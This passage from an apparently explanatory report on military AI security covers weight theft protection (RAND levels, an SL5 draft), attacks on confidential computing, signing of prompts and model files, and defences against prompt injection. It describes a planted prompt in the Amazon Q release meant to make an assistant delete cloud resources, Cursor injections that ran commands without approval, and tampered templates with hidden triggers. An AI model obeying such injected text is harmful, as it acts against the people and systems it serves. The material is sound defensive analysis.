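A military that depends heavily on a model may struggle to switch it off. Olson (2026), in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command used Claude for intelligence assessments and target identification during strikes on Iran. Hours earlier, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using it. Olson writes that Claude was so deeply built into the Pentagon's systems that removing it would take months. Nobody had said Claude was compromised, so the case doesn't directly show what commanders would do after a breach. But the same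 dependence might prevent them from promptly shutting off a compromised model, even if a security officer advised it.

### Which design choices contain a breach

How far a breach spreads depends largely on choices made earlier in the programme, and one breach does not necessarily compromise the whole programme. An altered prompt in one application may affect only that application, whereas the theft of a base model affects every application built on it. Cloud One falls between these cases, because the disruption was widespread but, according to the AP's source, no mission-critical system was harmed.

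| Design choice | What it contains | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Models from different developers | A backdoor, theft or outage that affects one model | Separate prompts, tests and user training for each; more weight files to guard |
| Separate keys for each application | The theft of one key | More keys to store, replace and possibly lose |
| Separate control planes | An intruder who gains control of one platform | Much of the saving that sharing was meant to bring |
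| Updates in stages | Tampering that somebody notices before the last stage | Slower security fixes |
| A manual fallback | An outage, or a shutdown after a breach | Staff time and regular practice |

Using different models reduces the risk of total failure but makes it more likely that at least one model is breached. Suppose ten of the twenty applications use one model and ten use another, each with an independent 2% chance of compromise. The chance of losing all twenty falls from 2% with a single model to 0.04%, but the chance of losing at least ten rises from 2% to about 4%.

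The Pentagon has been adding suppliers. According to the website Live in the Future, Anthropic was the only company with a model on the classified networks five months before the department announced its agreements with eight companies. But eight suppliers don't provide much protection if each application works with only one of their models. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that swapping one model for another on a classified network takes minutes, while retraining the people who rely on it takes much longer. That first estimate presumably covers only installation, since Palantir also had to replace prompts and workflows. A second model is a usable backup only if the programme has already written and tested prompts for it.

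Using different models doesn't limit a breach if they all run on the same platform, because an intruder in the control plane could reach every one of them. Separate keys are hardly better than a single key if the control plane can use them all, so the programme has to keep them in a system that the platform's administrators can't control. Separate control planes address the problem more directly, but each one needs skilled administrators and its own updates, and several badly run platforms may be easier to break into than one good one.

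Staged updates work best against obvious tampering. If the new prompt goes to one brigade first and the assistant starts writing nonsense, the other nineteen brigades never receive it. But a slight bias against forward units could take months to show, and no programme is likely to hold back an update for that long. Delays can also be dangerous when the update fixes a flaw that attackers already know about.

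A manual fallback lowers c, so the programme can switch off a suspect system sooner, though it doesn't keep anyone out or protect any secrets. The fallback works only if enough people remember how to do the job, which takes practice. The brigade's clerks could rank a small random sample of transport requests by hand each week without seeing the assistant's answers. That would keep them in practice, and comparing their rankings with the assistant's might also reveal an unsuspected bias.

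## Protecting the weights

An owner can't recall a weights file once it is stolen, so protecting the weights mostly means keeping thieves from reaching them. How much protection a programme needs depends on who is likely to try to steal its weights. RAND defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each of which should stop the class of attacker with the same number in its five-class scheme. With its experts, RAND also drew up a benchmark for each level, which lists measures as a rough minimum.

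### RAND's five security levels

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Some of the benchmark measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | Multifactor authentication; access logs; basic security training |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists (OC2) | Weights only on servers, never on local devices; encryption keys in a central management system; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard; approval by several people; two independent security layers |
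| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber powers (OC4) | Output limits built into hardware; confidential computing; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | A completely isolated network; supervised access for everyone; eight independent layers |

Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. RAND's claims get more cautious as the attackers get stronger. An SL1 system "can likely thwart" amateurs, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" top-priority state operations. The experts largely agreed on what belongs in SL1 and SL2, but disagreed deeply about SL4 and SL5.

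The benchmarks cover theft but not tampering, and RAND offers them as guidance to adapt rather than a test to pass. They still show how a defence programme's needs can conflict with securing its weights. The logistics assistant is designed to run on a field laptop, which breaks the SL2 rule against weights on local devices. The programme might compensate in other ways, but without such measures the laptop falls short of SL2, a level meant to stop attackers no more capable than professional opportunists.

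### What the main measures do

Keeping fewer copies of the weights is among the cheapest measures. If each site has a 2% chance of theft per year, the invented figure used earlier, a model stored at twenty sites has a 33% chance of being stolen in a year, and one stored at five sites about 10%. RAND considers reducing the number of copies critical because many other controls depend on it. A defence programme can't reduce them below one per disconnected network, since each of those networks needs its own copy.

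Limiting who can reach the weights works in a similar way. Suppose n people have access, and each has a chance r per year of turning disloyal or losing their credentials to a thief. If any one of them can copy the file, the chance that somebody can steal it is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ.

If copying takes two people, it falls to

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ − n × r × (1 − r)ⁿ⁻¹.

With r at an invented 0.5%, the results are as follows.

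| People with access | One person is enough | Two people have to agree |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 18% | 1.7% |
| 10 | 4.9% | 0.11% |

The real benefit would be smaller, because a foreign service that knows about the rule will try to recruit two people. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, unfeasible or unjustified.

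Encryption at rest means storing the weights in scrambled form. It protects the weights on a stolen disk or backup as long as the thief doesn't also get the key. At SL5, RAND recommends having no alternative way to recover a lost key. This gives thieves one less way to get the key, but an owner who loses the key also loses that copy of the model.

An isolated network removes the easiest remote routes to the weights, and vetting reduces the chance that insiders help a thief. The hardware supply also needs protection, because someone who alters a chip during manufacture may be able to bypass all the other defences. At SL5, RAND would accept hardware and software only from in-house developers or extremely reliable suppliers.

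RAND recommends several independent layers of security because any one of them may fail. An attacker with a 50% chance of getting past each layer would get past two layers 25% of the time and eight layers only 0.4% of the time. These figures hold only if the layers share no weakness. If one administrator account can switch off all eight, an attacker only needs to take over that account.

### The SL5 Standard

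In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) begin to turn the top level into detailed requirements. They work with the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security engineers from leading AI laboratories. The group wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding they need it.

The March 2026 draft contains 43 controls in ten families. It is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the American government's general catalogue of security controls, so it lists what SL5 adds to controls that many organisations already use. The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare. Later versions should build on the requirements for Impact Level 6, one of the Pentagon's tiers for classified information.

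The design has an isolated network with even more isolated areas inside it, called Weight Enclaves. Training, fine-tuning and running the model all happen in an enclave, where only tested and signed code is allowed. Researchers and their experiments stay in the wider isolated network. All the equipment is in Red Zones, rooms built to American standards for handling top-level intelligence.

Thiergart and colleagues wrote the draft mainly for laboratories close to automating AI research, so its relevance to a defence programme is an inference. Three of its controls show what applying it to the logistics assistant would involve.

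Dual authorisation, control AC-3(2), requires two people to approve a sensitive action. For example, an engineer at the integrator who wants to export new fine-tuned weights to the classified network needs a second person's approval. One of the two must be a custodian from the most heavily vetted group of staff. The draft suggests enforcing the rule with cryptography, for example by splitting the decryption key K. The system picks a random string a of the same length and calculates

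b = K ⊕ a,

where ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. One person gets a and the other gets b. Neither string alone reveals anything about K, but a ⊕ b gives K back. The drawback is delay. A unit that needs an urgent repair to its model at night has to find both people.

Control SC-7(10), on preventing exfiltration, requires a cap on outgoing data built into the hardware around a Weight Enclave, so that it holds even if an intruder controls all the software inside. The draft gives no figure for the cap and assumes that the weights are much larger than the output users need, which is less true of small models. If the cap were 15 megabytes a day, just enough for the logistics assistant's ordinary answers, a thief who could use all of it could take 15 megabytes of weights a day.

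| Model | Time to steal an exact copy | Time after 16-fold compression |
|---|---|---|
| 140 gigabytes | 26 years | 1.6 years |
| One terabyte | 183 years | 11 years |

The cap therefore protects a large model well, but a patient thief could steal a compressed copy of the smaller one while it was still useful. RAND's experts disagreed about output limits in general. Some thought them extremely useful and easy to tolerate, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work.

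Control SA-4 requires contracts for AI chips to specify security features, such as a protected store for keys and memory that the rest of the server can't read. The contracts must also require shielded racks for systems that process the protected weights, because an adversary can learn secrets from a machine's radio emissions. The racks should weaken these signals by 100 decibels, a ten-billionfold cut in power. A brigade probably couldn't negotiate such terms with a chipmaker, so a ministry or its cloud host would have to.

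### Why the decisions come years ahead

Engineers have to build most of these features into a chip's design before it goes to the factory, so a buyer who asks for them once the chips are on sale will have to wait for a later generation.

Builders would have to tear out much of an ordinary data centre to turn it into a Red Zone. The zone's walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier with radio shielding, and every pipe and cable that passes through it needs protection. The zone also has its own power conditioning and, wherever safety codes allow, no windows.

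Staffing a Red Zone also takes time. Only people at the highest of the draft's five sensitivity levels may enter one without an escort, and two authorised people must always be present. Keeping a room staffed around the clock therefore takes 336 hours of work a week, or at least nine people, not counting holiday cover. Each needs a background investigation with interviews, repeated every 13 months.

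Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private companies can vet people well enough to stop the most capable states, and leave open whether governments will have to help. A defence programme can already use government clearances, but many of the model developer's staff may not have one.

### Confidential computing

Encryption at rest doesn't protect weights while a model is running, because an ordinary server decrypts them into its memory. Confidential computing narrows this gap by keeping the weights encrypted everywhere outside a protected part of the hardware. That hardware also proves which software it is running before it receives the key, a step called attestation. In the design that Thiergart and colleagues want for AI chips, it would work roughly like this:

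1. The manufacturer builds a unique secret key into the chip.
2. When the chip starts, it computes a fingerprint of the software it loads and signs the fingerprint with that key.
3. A separate key server checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the approved version.
4. If they match, the key server sends the decryption key for the weights through an encrypted channel that only the chip can read.
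5. The chip blocks the rest of the server from its memory, decrypts the weights and runs the model. It encrypts results again before they leave.

Confidential computing encrypts data in a server's main memory, so an administrator who copied that memory would get only scrambled data. RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that this was the right next step for protecting weights, although the technology was not ready for everyday use in mid-2024.

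Current products don't fully match the design. Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on a protected area in the server's main processor to isolate their memory and check their code, so a flaw in that processor can expose the AI chip too. A compromised server might also be able to combine several approved operations into a sequence that leaks the weights. The draft suggests making the chip accept only approved sequences, or merging the operations into larger blocks and checking those for leaks.

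Attestation shows that the expected software is running, but not that it is free of flaws. If the approved weights already contain a trained backdoor, the chip will protect them as it would clean weights.

### Physical attacks and captured devices

In autumn 2025, academic researchers published low-cost attacks on confidential computing. Battering RAM used a circuit board costing about $50, placed between a server's processor and its older DDR4 memory. TEE.fail used equipment costing less than $1,000 to read the traffic to newer DDR5 memory. It recovered keys that Intel processors use for attestation, which would let an attacker pass off an unprotected machine as a protected one. TEE.fail also showed that this could undermine the attestation of Nvidia's AI chips. On AMD processors, it extracted signing keys from software running in a protected virtual machine, but not the processor's own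 attestation keys.

Both attacks require physical access to the server and control of much of its software. Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to resist physical attacks of this kind. Thiergart and colleagues make the same point about commercial AI chips in general, and want tamper protection wherever a chip holds decrypted data. In a data centre, guards and locked rooms can partly compensate for this weakness. The attacks matter most when the attacker is a cloud host's own technician or a supplier who handles the server before delivery.

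An enemy who captures a field device has the hardware, plenty of time and probably a laboratory. Manufacturers exclude these conditions from their security claims. Attestation could stop a connected device from getting its key after the army reports it missing, but this doesn't help with the logistics assistant's laptop, which has to work offline.

Hardware that erases its keys when somebody opens it would help, though a skilled state might defeat it and a hard knock might trigger it. It is safer to use a model on the laptop that was not trained on secret material. The enemy could still study that model, but would learn little about the brigade from its weights.

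### How far classified networks solve the problem

A classified network already has much of what RAND's SL5 requires, including separation from the internet, cleared staff and guarded rooms. Governments can also use NSA-certified encryption devices, which private companies generally can't get without a government contract. One SL5 measure is protection equivalent to that for top-secret intelligence.

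A classified network doesn't necessarily have a hardware cap on outgoing data, AI chips that can resist a compromised server, or a rule that only signed code may touch the weights. The SL5 draft is also stricter than the usual rules in places. For example, the usual rules require hardened, alarmed conduits only for cables that carry unencrypted data, but the draft requires them for all Weight Enclave traffic that leaves a Red Zone.

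Senator Mark Warner said at a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 11 June 2026 that Mythos, Anthropic's most capable hacking model, had needed only hours to break into "almost all of our classified systems". He said he had heard this from General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and US Cyber Command.

An unnamed American official later gave a narrower account, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). The official said Anthropic and American intelligence agencies had tested highly secure government systems together, and Mythos had identified some vulnerabilities within hours. This did not mean the model could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment. The White House and the Defense Department did not immediately respond, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos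 finds vulnerabilities in classified US govt systems* (2026).

Many people online had thought Warner was describing an attack on the NSA. Shashank Joshi, defence editor of The Economist, said he had quoted Warner accurately but the quotation had lost its context as it spread. IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* describes the exercise as an authorised drill. The headline is overstated, because the article does not dispute Warner's statement and corrects only the idea that outsiders had broken in.

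Accounts of what Mythos did still conflict. Warner was repeating what a general had told him, while the milder version comes from one anonymous official. Neither account identifies the systems, mentions model weights, or makes clear whether the testers started outside the networks or already had access. If they had access, the test provides little evidence about how well an air gap keeps people out, but it suggests that anyone who gets in could quickly find a way further.

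Even the milder version is a problem for a programme that relies on isolation alone, because software on an isolated network has the same kinds of flaws as software elsewhere and often gets its fixes later. Tools that find these flaws may also spread quickly. More than 100 security experts and company leaders wrote that the Mythos models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, according to the Associated Press. Defenders can use the same tools to find the flaws first, but they then have to repair every affected system, because a thief needs only one that hasn't been fixed.

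### What laboratories disclose about their own level

AI laboratories publish more about the security they plan than about the security they have achieved. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* examined two such plans. Google DeepMind's called for only Security Level 2 (SL2) around models that could substantially increase someone's ability to cause a mass-casualty event. OpenAI's didn't commit the company to any specific security measures, even for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Both plans date from early 2025, and such documents change often, so neither is good evidence of what the companies do now.

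Anthropic's 2025 standard, described earlier, did not aim to stop state programmes that specifically target the company, so it was not meant to reach SL5. Senior security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the SL5 draft as individuals, which doesn't show that their companies meet it. No laboratory appears to have published an outside assessment that places it at one of RAND's levels.

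Developers' silence about their defences is partly reasonable, since a detailed account would help attackers. But a ministry that buys a commercial model shouldn't assume that the developer protects the original weights as well as the ministry protects its copy. It could ask for an assessment of the developer's security under a secrecy agreement.

### Whether SL5 is attainable, and at what cost

RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community. Nevo, who led that study, now argues that the United States could achieve it in two or three years with a national effort. Nevo thinks companies won't do it alone because they bear only part of the harm from a theft, and a company that spends heavily on security may fall behind its competitors.

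Under the plan, the government would share its tamper-protection technology with chipmakers, fund ways to prove mathematically that software is free of certain flaws, and help vet staff. The Defense Department or the Department of Energy would first build small secure sites that run models but don't train them, then full-scale data centres costing tens of billions of dollars. Every three months, the NSA, Cyber Command and the CIA would test important AI systems by attacking them with undisclosed software flaws, physical break-ins and deception.

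Some of the experts RAND interviewed would consider this a waste of money. At one extreme, they claimed that no system could ever be a significant obstacle to a top-priority operation by a leading state. There are good reasons to think so. The weights have to be readable somewhere for the model to run, people have to maintain the machines, and the attacker can keep trying for years. Suppose an SL5 site stops 80% of top-priority operations and faces one a year. The chance that at least one succeeds within five years is

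1 − 0.8⁵ = 67%.

If a site stops 95% of theft attempts, the chance that at least one of five independent attempts succeeds is 23%. Nobody has measured how often sites stop such attempts, but a site can meet RAND's definition by stopping "most" operations, so it could still eventually lose its weights.

Sceptics have a stronger case against promising permanent secrecy than against investing in protection. A state can run only a few top-priority operations a year, so if nothing less can defeat the defence, it has to choose between this model and other targets. Such a defence also stops the far more numerous attempts made with fewer resources. Delaying a theft has some value too, though less if the weights contain lasting military secrets.

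Stopping tampering may be even harder, because money and buildings alone won't do it. The SL5 draft requires screening all outside data for content designed to manipulate a model, but Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best current methods don't work against sophisticated adversaries.

Apart from expense, the main drawbacks are slower work and restricted access. Programmers in a Weight Enclave can't quickly try out a line of code, because all code must first be tested and signed. Large transfers between enclaves must go on encrypted drives, which might make it impossible to train one model across several sites. RAND would prohibit connecting outside devices to the isolated network, even to repair a critical fault.

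Nevo proposes developing the tools now but using them only once a model becomes important enough. This would avoid disrupting ordinary work until then, but it assumes that somebody will recognise in time that a model has become that important. It also leaves the risk that a thief has already copied the model from a less protected system.

For the logistics assistant, full SL5 protection would probably cost more than the model is worth. If the protection delays a corrected parts list by weeks, a brigade may start using an unapproved chatbot, which could expose more than theft of the weights would have. A targeting model that runs in two or three data centres is a much better candidate for SL5. If the armed forces want the same model on hundreds of vehicles, however, its weights will be only as safe as the least protected vehicle.

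## Checking prompts, configuration and model files

A programme can protect its weights by restricting access to them, but many people have to handle the prompts, templates and settings of a system like the logistics assistant. The programme can instead check that the files running at the brigade are the approved ones. Software companies have published methods for this, and a few large suppliers use them. All the public evidence of their use is from commercial settings, so it is an inference that they also apply to the assistant.

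### From a hash to a signed release

A hash is a checksum, the short file fingerprint described earlier. SHA-256, a common hashing method, turns any file, from a one-line prompt to a 140-gigabyte model, into 256 bits. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing a single letter flips about half of the bits. The chance that an altered file happens to have the same hash as the original is 1 in 2²⁵⁶, or about 1 in 10⁷⁷.

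Hashes alone don't help if the attacker can replace the published hash along with the file. A digital signature deals with this. The approver holds a private key, which stays secret, and gives everyone else the matching public key. If L is the list of hashes, the approver calculates

σ = Sign(private key, L),

and anyone can then run

Verify(public key, L, σ),

which fails if either the list or the signature has changed. Without the private key, an attacker can't make a signature that fits a different list.

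The full chain of checks has five steps:

1. The integrator hashes every file in the release.
2. It puts the hashes in one list, called a manifest, and signs the list.
3. The build system records how it made each item, from which sources and on which machine, and signs that record too. This is the provenance.
4. Before loading the release, the brigade's software checks that an approved person or system signed the list, that the signature is valid, and that every file matches its hash.
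5. It repeats the comparison while the assistant is running.

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, recommends signing a single list covering all of a model's files. If each file had its own signature, users would have to collect and check every one, and the files could get out of sync. The paper also recommends signing as early as possible, because an insider could alter a model after training but before publication. Users should check the files when they download them and again just before loading them into memory.

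Anyone who steals the private key can sign anything, as the thief of Microsoft's publishing certificate apparently did in November. The coalition therefore favours certificates that expire soon after use. These normally depend on an online service, so a classified network would need its own version or conventional keys in well-guarded hardware.

### What happens when one word changes

Suppose a release of the logistics assistant has four files, and the system prompt includes the sentence "Rank the most urgent request first." Somebody changes "urgent" to "complete" while the release is on its way to the brigade. The hashes below are invented and shortened.

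| File | Hash in the signed list | Hash at the brigade |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 7c1e…90ab | 7c1e…90ab |
| System prompt | 3fa8…d214 | b05c…6e97 |
| Chat template | e962…17cf | e962…17cf |
| Tool list | 58d0…a3b6 | 58d0…a3b6 |

The prompt no longer matches its hash in the signed list, so the software will not load the release. The attacker could put the new hash in the list, but then the list's signature would fail. If he signed the altered list with his own key, the signature would be valid, and the brigade's software would detect the change only if it had a list of permitted signers.

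Sending an old release could work better for the attacker. Its signature is genuine, so a version with a known flaw passes every check unless the software refuses anything older than the current version. If the attacker changes the word before the integrator signs, the brigade has nothing to detect.

The check also rejects an extra space at the end of a line just as it rejects sabotage, so every small correction needs a new signed release. This is a real difficulty for a unit that finds a mistake at night.

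### Checking again while the assistant runs

A file can change after the software has checked it, and an administrator may be able to edit the prompt in memory without touching the file. The programme therefore has to check the full text that reaches the model. The system prompt, rules files and tool descriptions in that text should match the signed versions every time, while the retrieved documents and the user's question will differ.

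A gateway in front of the model could keep approved copies of s, r, t and the chat template. For each question, it would rebuild x from these copies and the logged documents, then compare the result with the text the model server received. This should expose a template that adds a hidden instruction only after a trigger phrase, because the approved copy would not add it.

Checking a few pages of text takes a fraction of a second, so the gateway can do it for every question. Hashing 140 gigabytes of model files takes 70 seconds at an assumed two gigabytes a second, which is acceptable when the model loads and perhaps once a day. The gateway needs different administrators from the model server, because an intruder who controls both can make the comparison succeed.

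When a closed model runs on a provider's servers, the programme can check only the text it sends. The provider might add its own instructions, or someone might change them on the live service, as happened with Grok. To check the rest of the input, the programme would need signed evidence from the provider.

### What the published specifications cover

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard format for the signed list, from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). The list and signature are in a separate file, so a publisher can sign a model without altering it. OMS can cover weights, configuration files, datasets and tokenizers, which split text into tokens. The announcement doesn't mention system prompts, but an integrator could include one by saving it as a file with the rest. The signature wouldn't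 cover a prompt that exists only in a database or on an administrator's web page.

The Coalition for Secure AI recommends OMS over several older formats, which it considers more complex or poorly suited to large models. Mihai Maruseac, who leads the model signing project, was also an editor of the coalition's paper, so the recommendation isn't independent. By May 2026 the project's software had reached version 1.1.1, according to its package page, *model-signing 1.1.1*.

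OMS shows who signed a model, while SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) mainly covers how it was built. SLSA version 1.2 has three levels for the build process.

| Build level | What it requires |
|---|---|
| 1 | A provenance record that identifies the product by its hash and describes how the producer made it |
| 2 | A hosted build service, not someone's own computer, which creates and signs the record |
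| 3 | Builds that can't affect one another, and a signing key that the build's own steps can't reach |

SLSA Level 1 has no protection against forgery, so it mostly catches mistakes. SLSA can cover any prompt that developers keep in the source repository and package through the build service, but not one that an administrator edits afterwards. A product's level doesn't depend on the levels of its components, so an integrator could build the assistant at Level 3 around a base model with no provenance.

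A bill of materials lists a product's components, so a programme can find every application that uses a compromised one. CycloneDX is a widely used format, and its version 1.7 became an international standard in Ecma International's *Standard ECMA-424* (2025). OWASP CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM* (March 2026) recommends listing tokenizers and prompt or chat templates as components.

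The guide's example entry for a chat template records only its format, ChatML, which is common. An altered template in the same format would have an identical entry. The example also identifies the model by its exact version in the publisher's repository, which fixes the template's text if the template comes from there. But the version wouldn't reveal a change that the integrator or somebody else made later, so an entry for a prompt or template should include a hash of the text.

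SPDX is an older format and an ISO standard, though the Coalition for Secure AI describes SPDX for AI as an emerging standard. The coalition says SPDX could also hold the signed list of hashes, but that it does more than signing requires.

On 12 May the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) recommended minimum contents for an AI bill of materials, in addition to those for ordinary software. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance* reports that these contents fall into seven groups. They include hashes, the history of the model and its datasets, and security controls against prompt injection, according to Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026). A buyer can see from a list of controls what the supplier claims to do about prompt injection, but still needs the prompt's hash to check whether the prompt has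 changed.

| Scheme | Model files | Prompts and configuration |
|---|---|---|
| OMS | A hash of every file in the release | Configuration files; a system prompt if someone saves it as a file |
| SLSA 1.2 | How and where the producer built them | Text that passes through the repository and build service |
| CycloneDX 1.7 | Identity, version, origin and training | Prompt and chat templates, sometimes only by name |
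| SPDX | Can hold a list of files and their hashes | A prompt, if someone lists it as a file |
| G7 minimum elements | Hashes and the model's history | Controls against prompt injection |

### Who signs, and who checks

NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025. This could matter to the Pentagon because Palantir's technology chief named NVIDIA's Nemotron among the replacements for Claude in Maven. Published accounts don't cover where Palantir gets its copy or whether it checks a signature.

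IBM signs models in its Granite family. The command in IBM's *Signature verification* specifies which IBM account must have signed the model, so a valid signature from any other account would fail the check. Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and data, has tried signing models automatically on upload. OpenSSF describes this as a prototype.

These examples show that signing large models is practical, but signing protects only the users who check the signatures. NVIDIA does not say how many do. It also tells users to download its public certificate from the same catalogue service as the model. An attacker who controlled that service might be able to replace the model, signature and certificate together, so a defence programme should get the certificate some other way.

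Models compressed by volunteers generally have no signature, and Liu and colleagues found that people can publish skills for coding assistants without signing them or passing a security review. In the Snyk scan they cite, 91% of confirmed malicious skills combined prompt injection with ordinary malware.

There is less evidence that organisations use bills of materials for AI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026) describes accelerating discussion among standards bodies, governments and security companies rather than widespread use. Governments are still revising the requirements for ordinary software too. CISA issued *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) jointly with the NSA, the FBI and foreign agencies on 29 July.

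### Why a signature would not have stopped the Amazon Q release

A valid signature proves that the holder of a key approved a file, but the file may still be unsafe. In the Amazon Q case, the attacker put malicious code in the official repository and Amazon's release process published it. Any signature added at the end of that process would have been genuine. The provenance would also have been accurate, because Amazon's system built the extension from Amazon's source code.

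Provenance works better when an attacker bypasses the build. SLSA gives the example of Codecov, a software testing company. An attacker used leaked credentials to upload a malicious file directly to where customers downloaded it. A provenance check would have shown that the file hadn't come from the expected build.

Four other measures might have stopped or limited the Amazon Q attack. The most direct was to restrict the build service's credentials. The stolen token could write to the repository, but a service that tests proposed changes usually needs only to read it. SLSA Level 3 also forbids builds from accessing the build platform's secrets. Whether a repository token counts as one of those secrets is debatable, but keeping it away from unapproved code would have prevented the attacker from stealing it this way.

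Review by a second person might also have worked, provided that the repository enforced it. SLSA's *Requirements for producing source* requires review by two trusted people for Level 4, its highest source level. The rule has to cover automation accounts, since the Amazon Q attacker used one, and the stolen token must not carry permission to turn it off. A reviewer might still have approved the change, because the prompt was not in the main version of the code.

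Behavioural tests before release could have caught what a reviewer missed. A tester would install the finished extension on a disposable machine with fake files and fake cloud keys, then record everything it does. In this case the planted code failed because of an error, so no files would have disappeared, but the tester might still have noticed that the extension tried to call the assistant at start-up for no apparent reason.

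Narrow tool permissions wouldn't have prevented the release, but they would have limited the damage if the prompt had worked, because an assistant without permission to delete cloud resources can't carry out a prompt to delete them.

### Testing the assistant's decisions before release

The logistics assistant's most worrying failure is a slight bias, which a test for deleted files won't detect. A better test is to run the same requests through the old and new prompts, with the same model and random seed, and examine the rankings that changed.

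Suppose the integrator replays 300 past requests from forward units, and the added preference for complete paperwork raises the share with low priority from 20% to 25%. If no other rankings change, fifteen requests move down and none move up. If each change were equally likely to go either way, the chance of this would be

(1/2)¹⁵ ≈ 1 in 33,000.

An analyst watching the live system took 109 days to notice the same bias. The replay could take an afternoon and wouldn't delay any real deliveries. The replay is more sensitive because it compares results for the same request, so changes in the requests from month to month don't affect the comparison.

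The attacker can respond by making the bias smaller. If only three rankings changed, all in the direction of the bias, the probability of that happening by chance would be one in eight, which is hardly suspicious. Real updates also change rankings for good reasons, so somebody has to decide which changes are legitimate. The replayed requests must also be real, because invented requests with every field filled in would never reveal a bias against incomplete forms.

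Tests like these are best at finding changes that affect ordinary work. They can't rule out a hidden trigger in the weights, the template or the code.

### Text that nobody can approve in advance

The integrator's signature on a release can't cover supplier bulletins and stock levels that arrive later. The supplier could sign each bulletin and the stock system could sign each answer, so that the brigade could check where the text came from and that nobody had changed it on the way. But if the supplier's own computer were compromised, the attacker's text would carry a valid signature.

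The integrator can approve a tool description and store its hash, so that the assistant refuses a new version until somebody reviews it. But the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common method of connecting models to other software, has no built-in check that a tool is still the approved one, as Gumbley and Ryan point out in *Coding Assistants Threaten the Software Supply Chain*. They advise developers to vet tool servers and rules files as carefully as any code library.

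Coding assistants can receive text from almost anywhere. Liu and colleagues describe a flaw in Cursor that let hidden instructions in a single unread message take over the assistant when a user asked it to summarise an inbox or chat channel. In versions before 2.0, visiting a website with hidden instructions could also make Cursor run commands without approval. Signing Cursor itself would not have helped, because the attack arrived as ordinary data.

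### How well defences against prompt injection have performed

Developers therefore try to stop the model from obeying instructions in its data. They may train it to ignore them, filter suspicious text or restrict what the assistant can do. But in the 2025 and 2026 experiments described in earlier sections, attackers who adapted to the defence got past StruQ and SecAlign in up to 70% of cases, and past a ban on running commands in 88% of tests on a coding assistant. The two rates aren't comparable, because the models, tasks and definitions of success differ. Tests that let attackers adapt are more informative than tests with a fixed set of attacks, since a real adversary can study a published defence and change its approach. Even then, failing to find an attack would be weak evidence of safety, because a more persistent attacker might succeed.

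Tests of a defence need to measure how many ordinary tasks the assistant still completes, as well as how often attacks succeed. The only defence that clearly protected the Mistral-8B agent from an altered template also stopped it from completing any ordinary tasks. Liu and colleagues say researchers need stronger evidence of which defences help in practice, based on what the assistant does as well as what it writes.

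Even a good filter struggles against repeated attempts. If it stops 99% of malicious bulletins and an adversary can send 200 different ones, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ = 87%,

assuming independent attempts. False alarms are a problem too. Suppose one bulletin in 10,000 is malicious, and the filter catches 90% of these but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. Fewer than one flag in a hundred is then a real attack, and the clerks who check the flags may soon stop reading them carefully. The percentages are invented, but any filter for rare attacks has this difficulty.

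### Limiting what the assistant can do

Since some harmful instructions will get through, the programme has to limit what the assistant can do when it obeys one. This is the principle of least privilege, under which each user or program gets only the permissions its job requires. If U is the set of actions the user may take, A the set the assistant ever needs and J the set needed for the current job, the software should allow only

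U ∩ A ∩ J,

the actions that are in all three sets. A logistician may have authority to cancel a shipment, but the assistant never needs to, so no text in a supplier's bulletin should be able to make it do so.

The logistics assistant has two tools. The stock lookup should be able to read the records that the current user may see, and to change nothing. The transport tool could save requests as drafts for an officer to send, with a limit on how many it can create. If it can create at most r drafts a day, each for at most v tonnes, and somebody notices the problem after t days, the assistant can misdirect no more than

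r × v × t

tonnes. With 20 drafts a day, two tonnes each and three days, that is 120 tonnes, even if the officer approves everything. The limit doesn't reduce the number of successful injections, but the programme can calculate it in advance, which it can't do for the behaviour of a model.

Restricting what a request can contain can also reduce leaks. If requests to a civilian haulier include a free-text field, an injected instruction could make the assistant copy a deployment timetable into that field. If a menu of ten choices replaces the free text, each request can carry only one digit. Eight requests could still spell out an eight-digit grid reference, so the assistant shouldn't be able to read unit locations unless the job requires them.

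These limits work only if software outside the model enforces them properly. Liu and colleagues cite a flaw in versions of Cursor before 2.3, which had a list of commands the assistant was allowed to run. Some commands built into the shell ran even when the list was empty.

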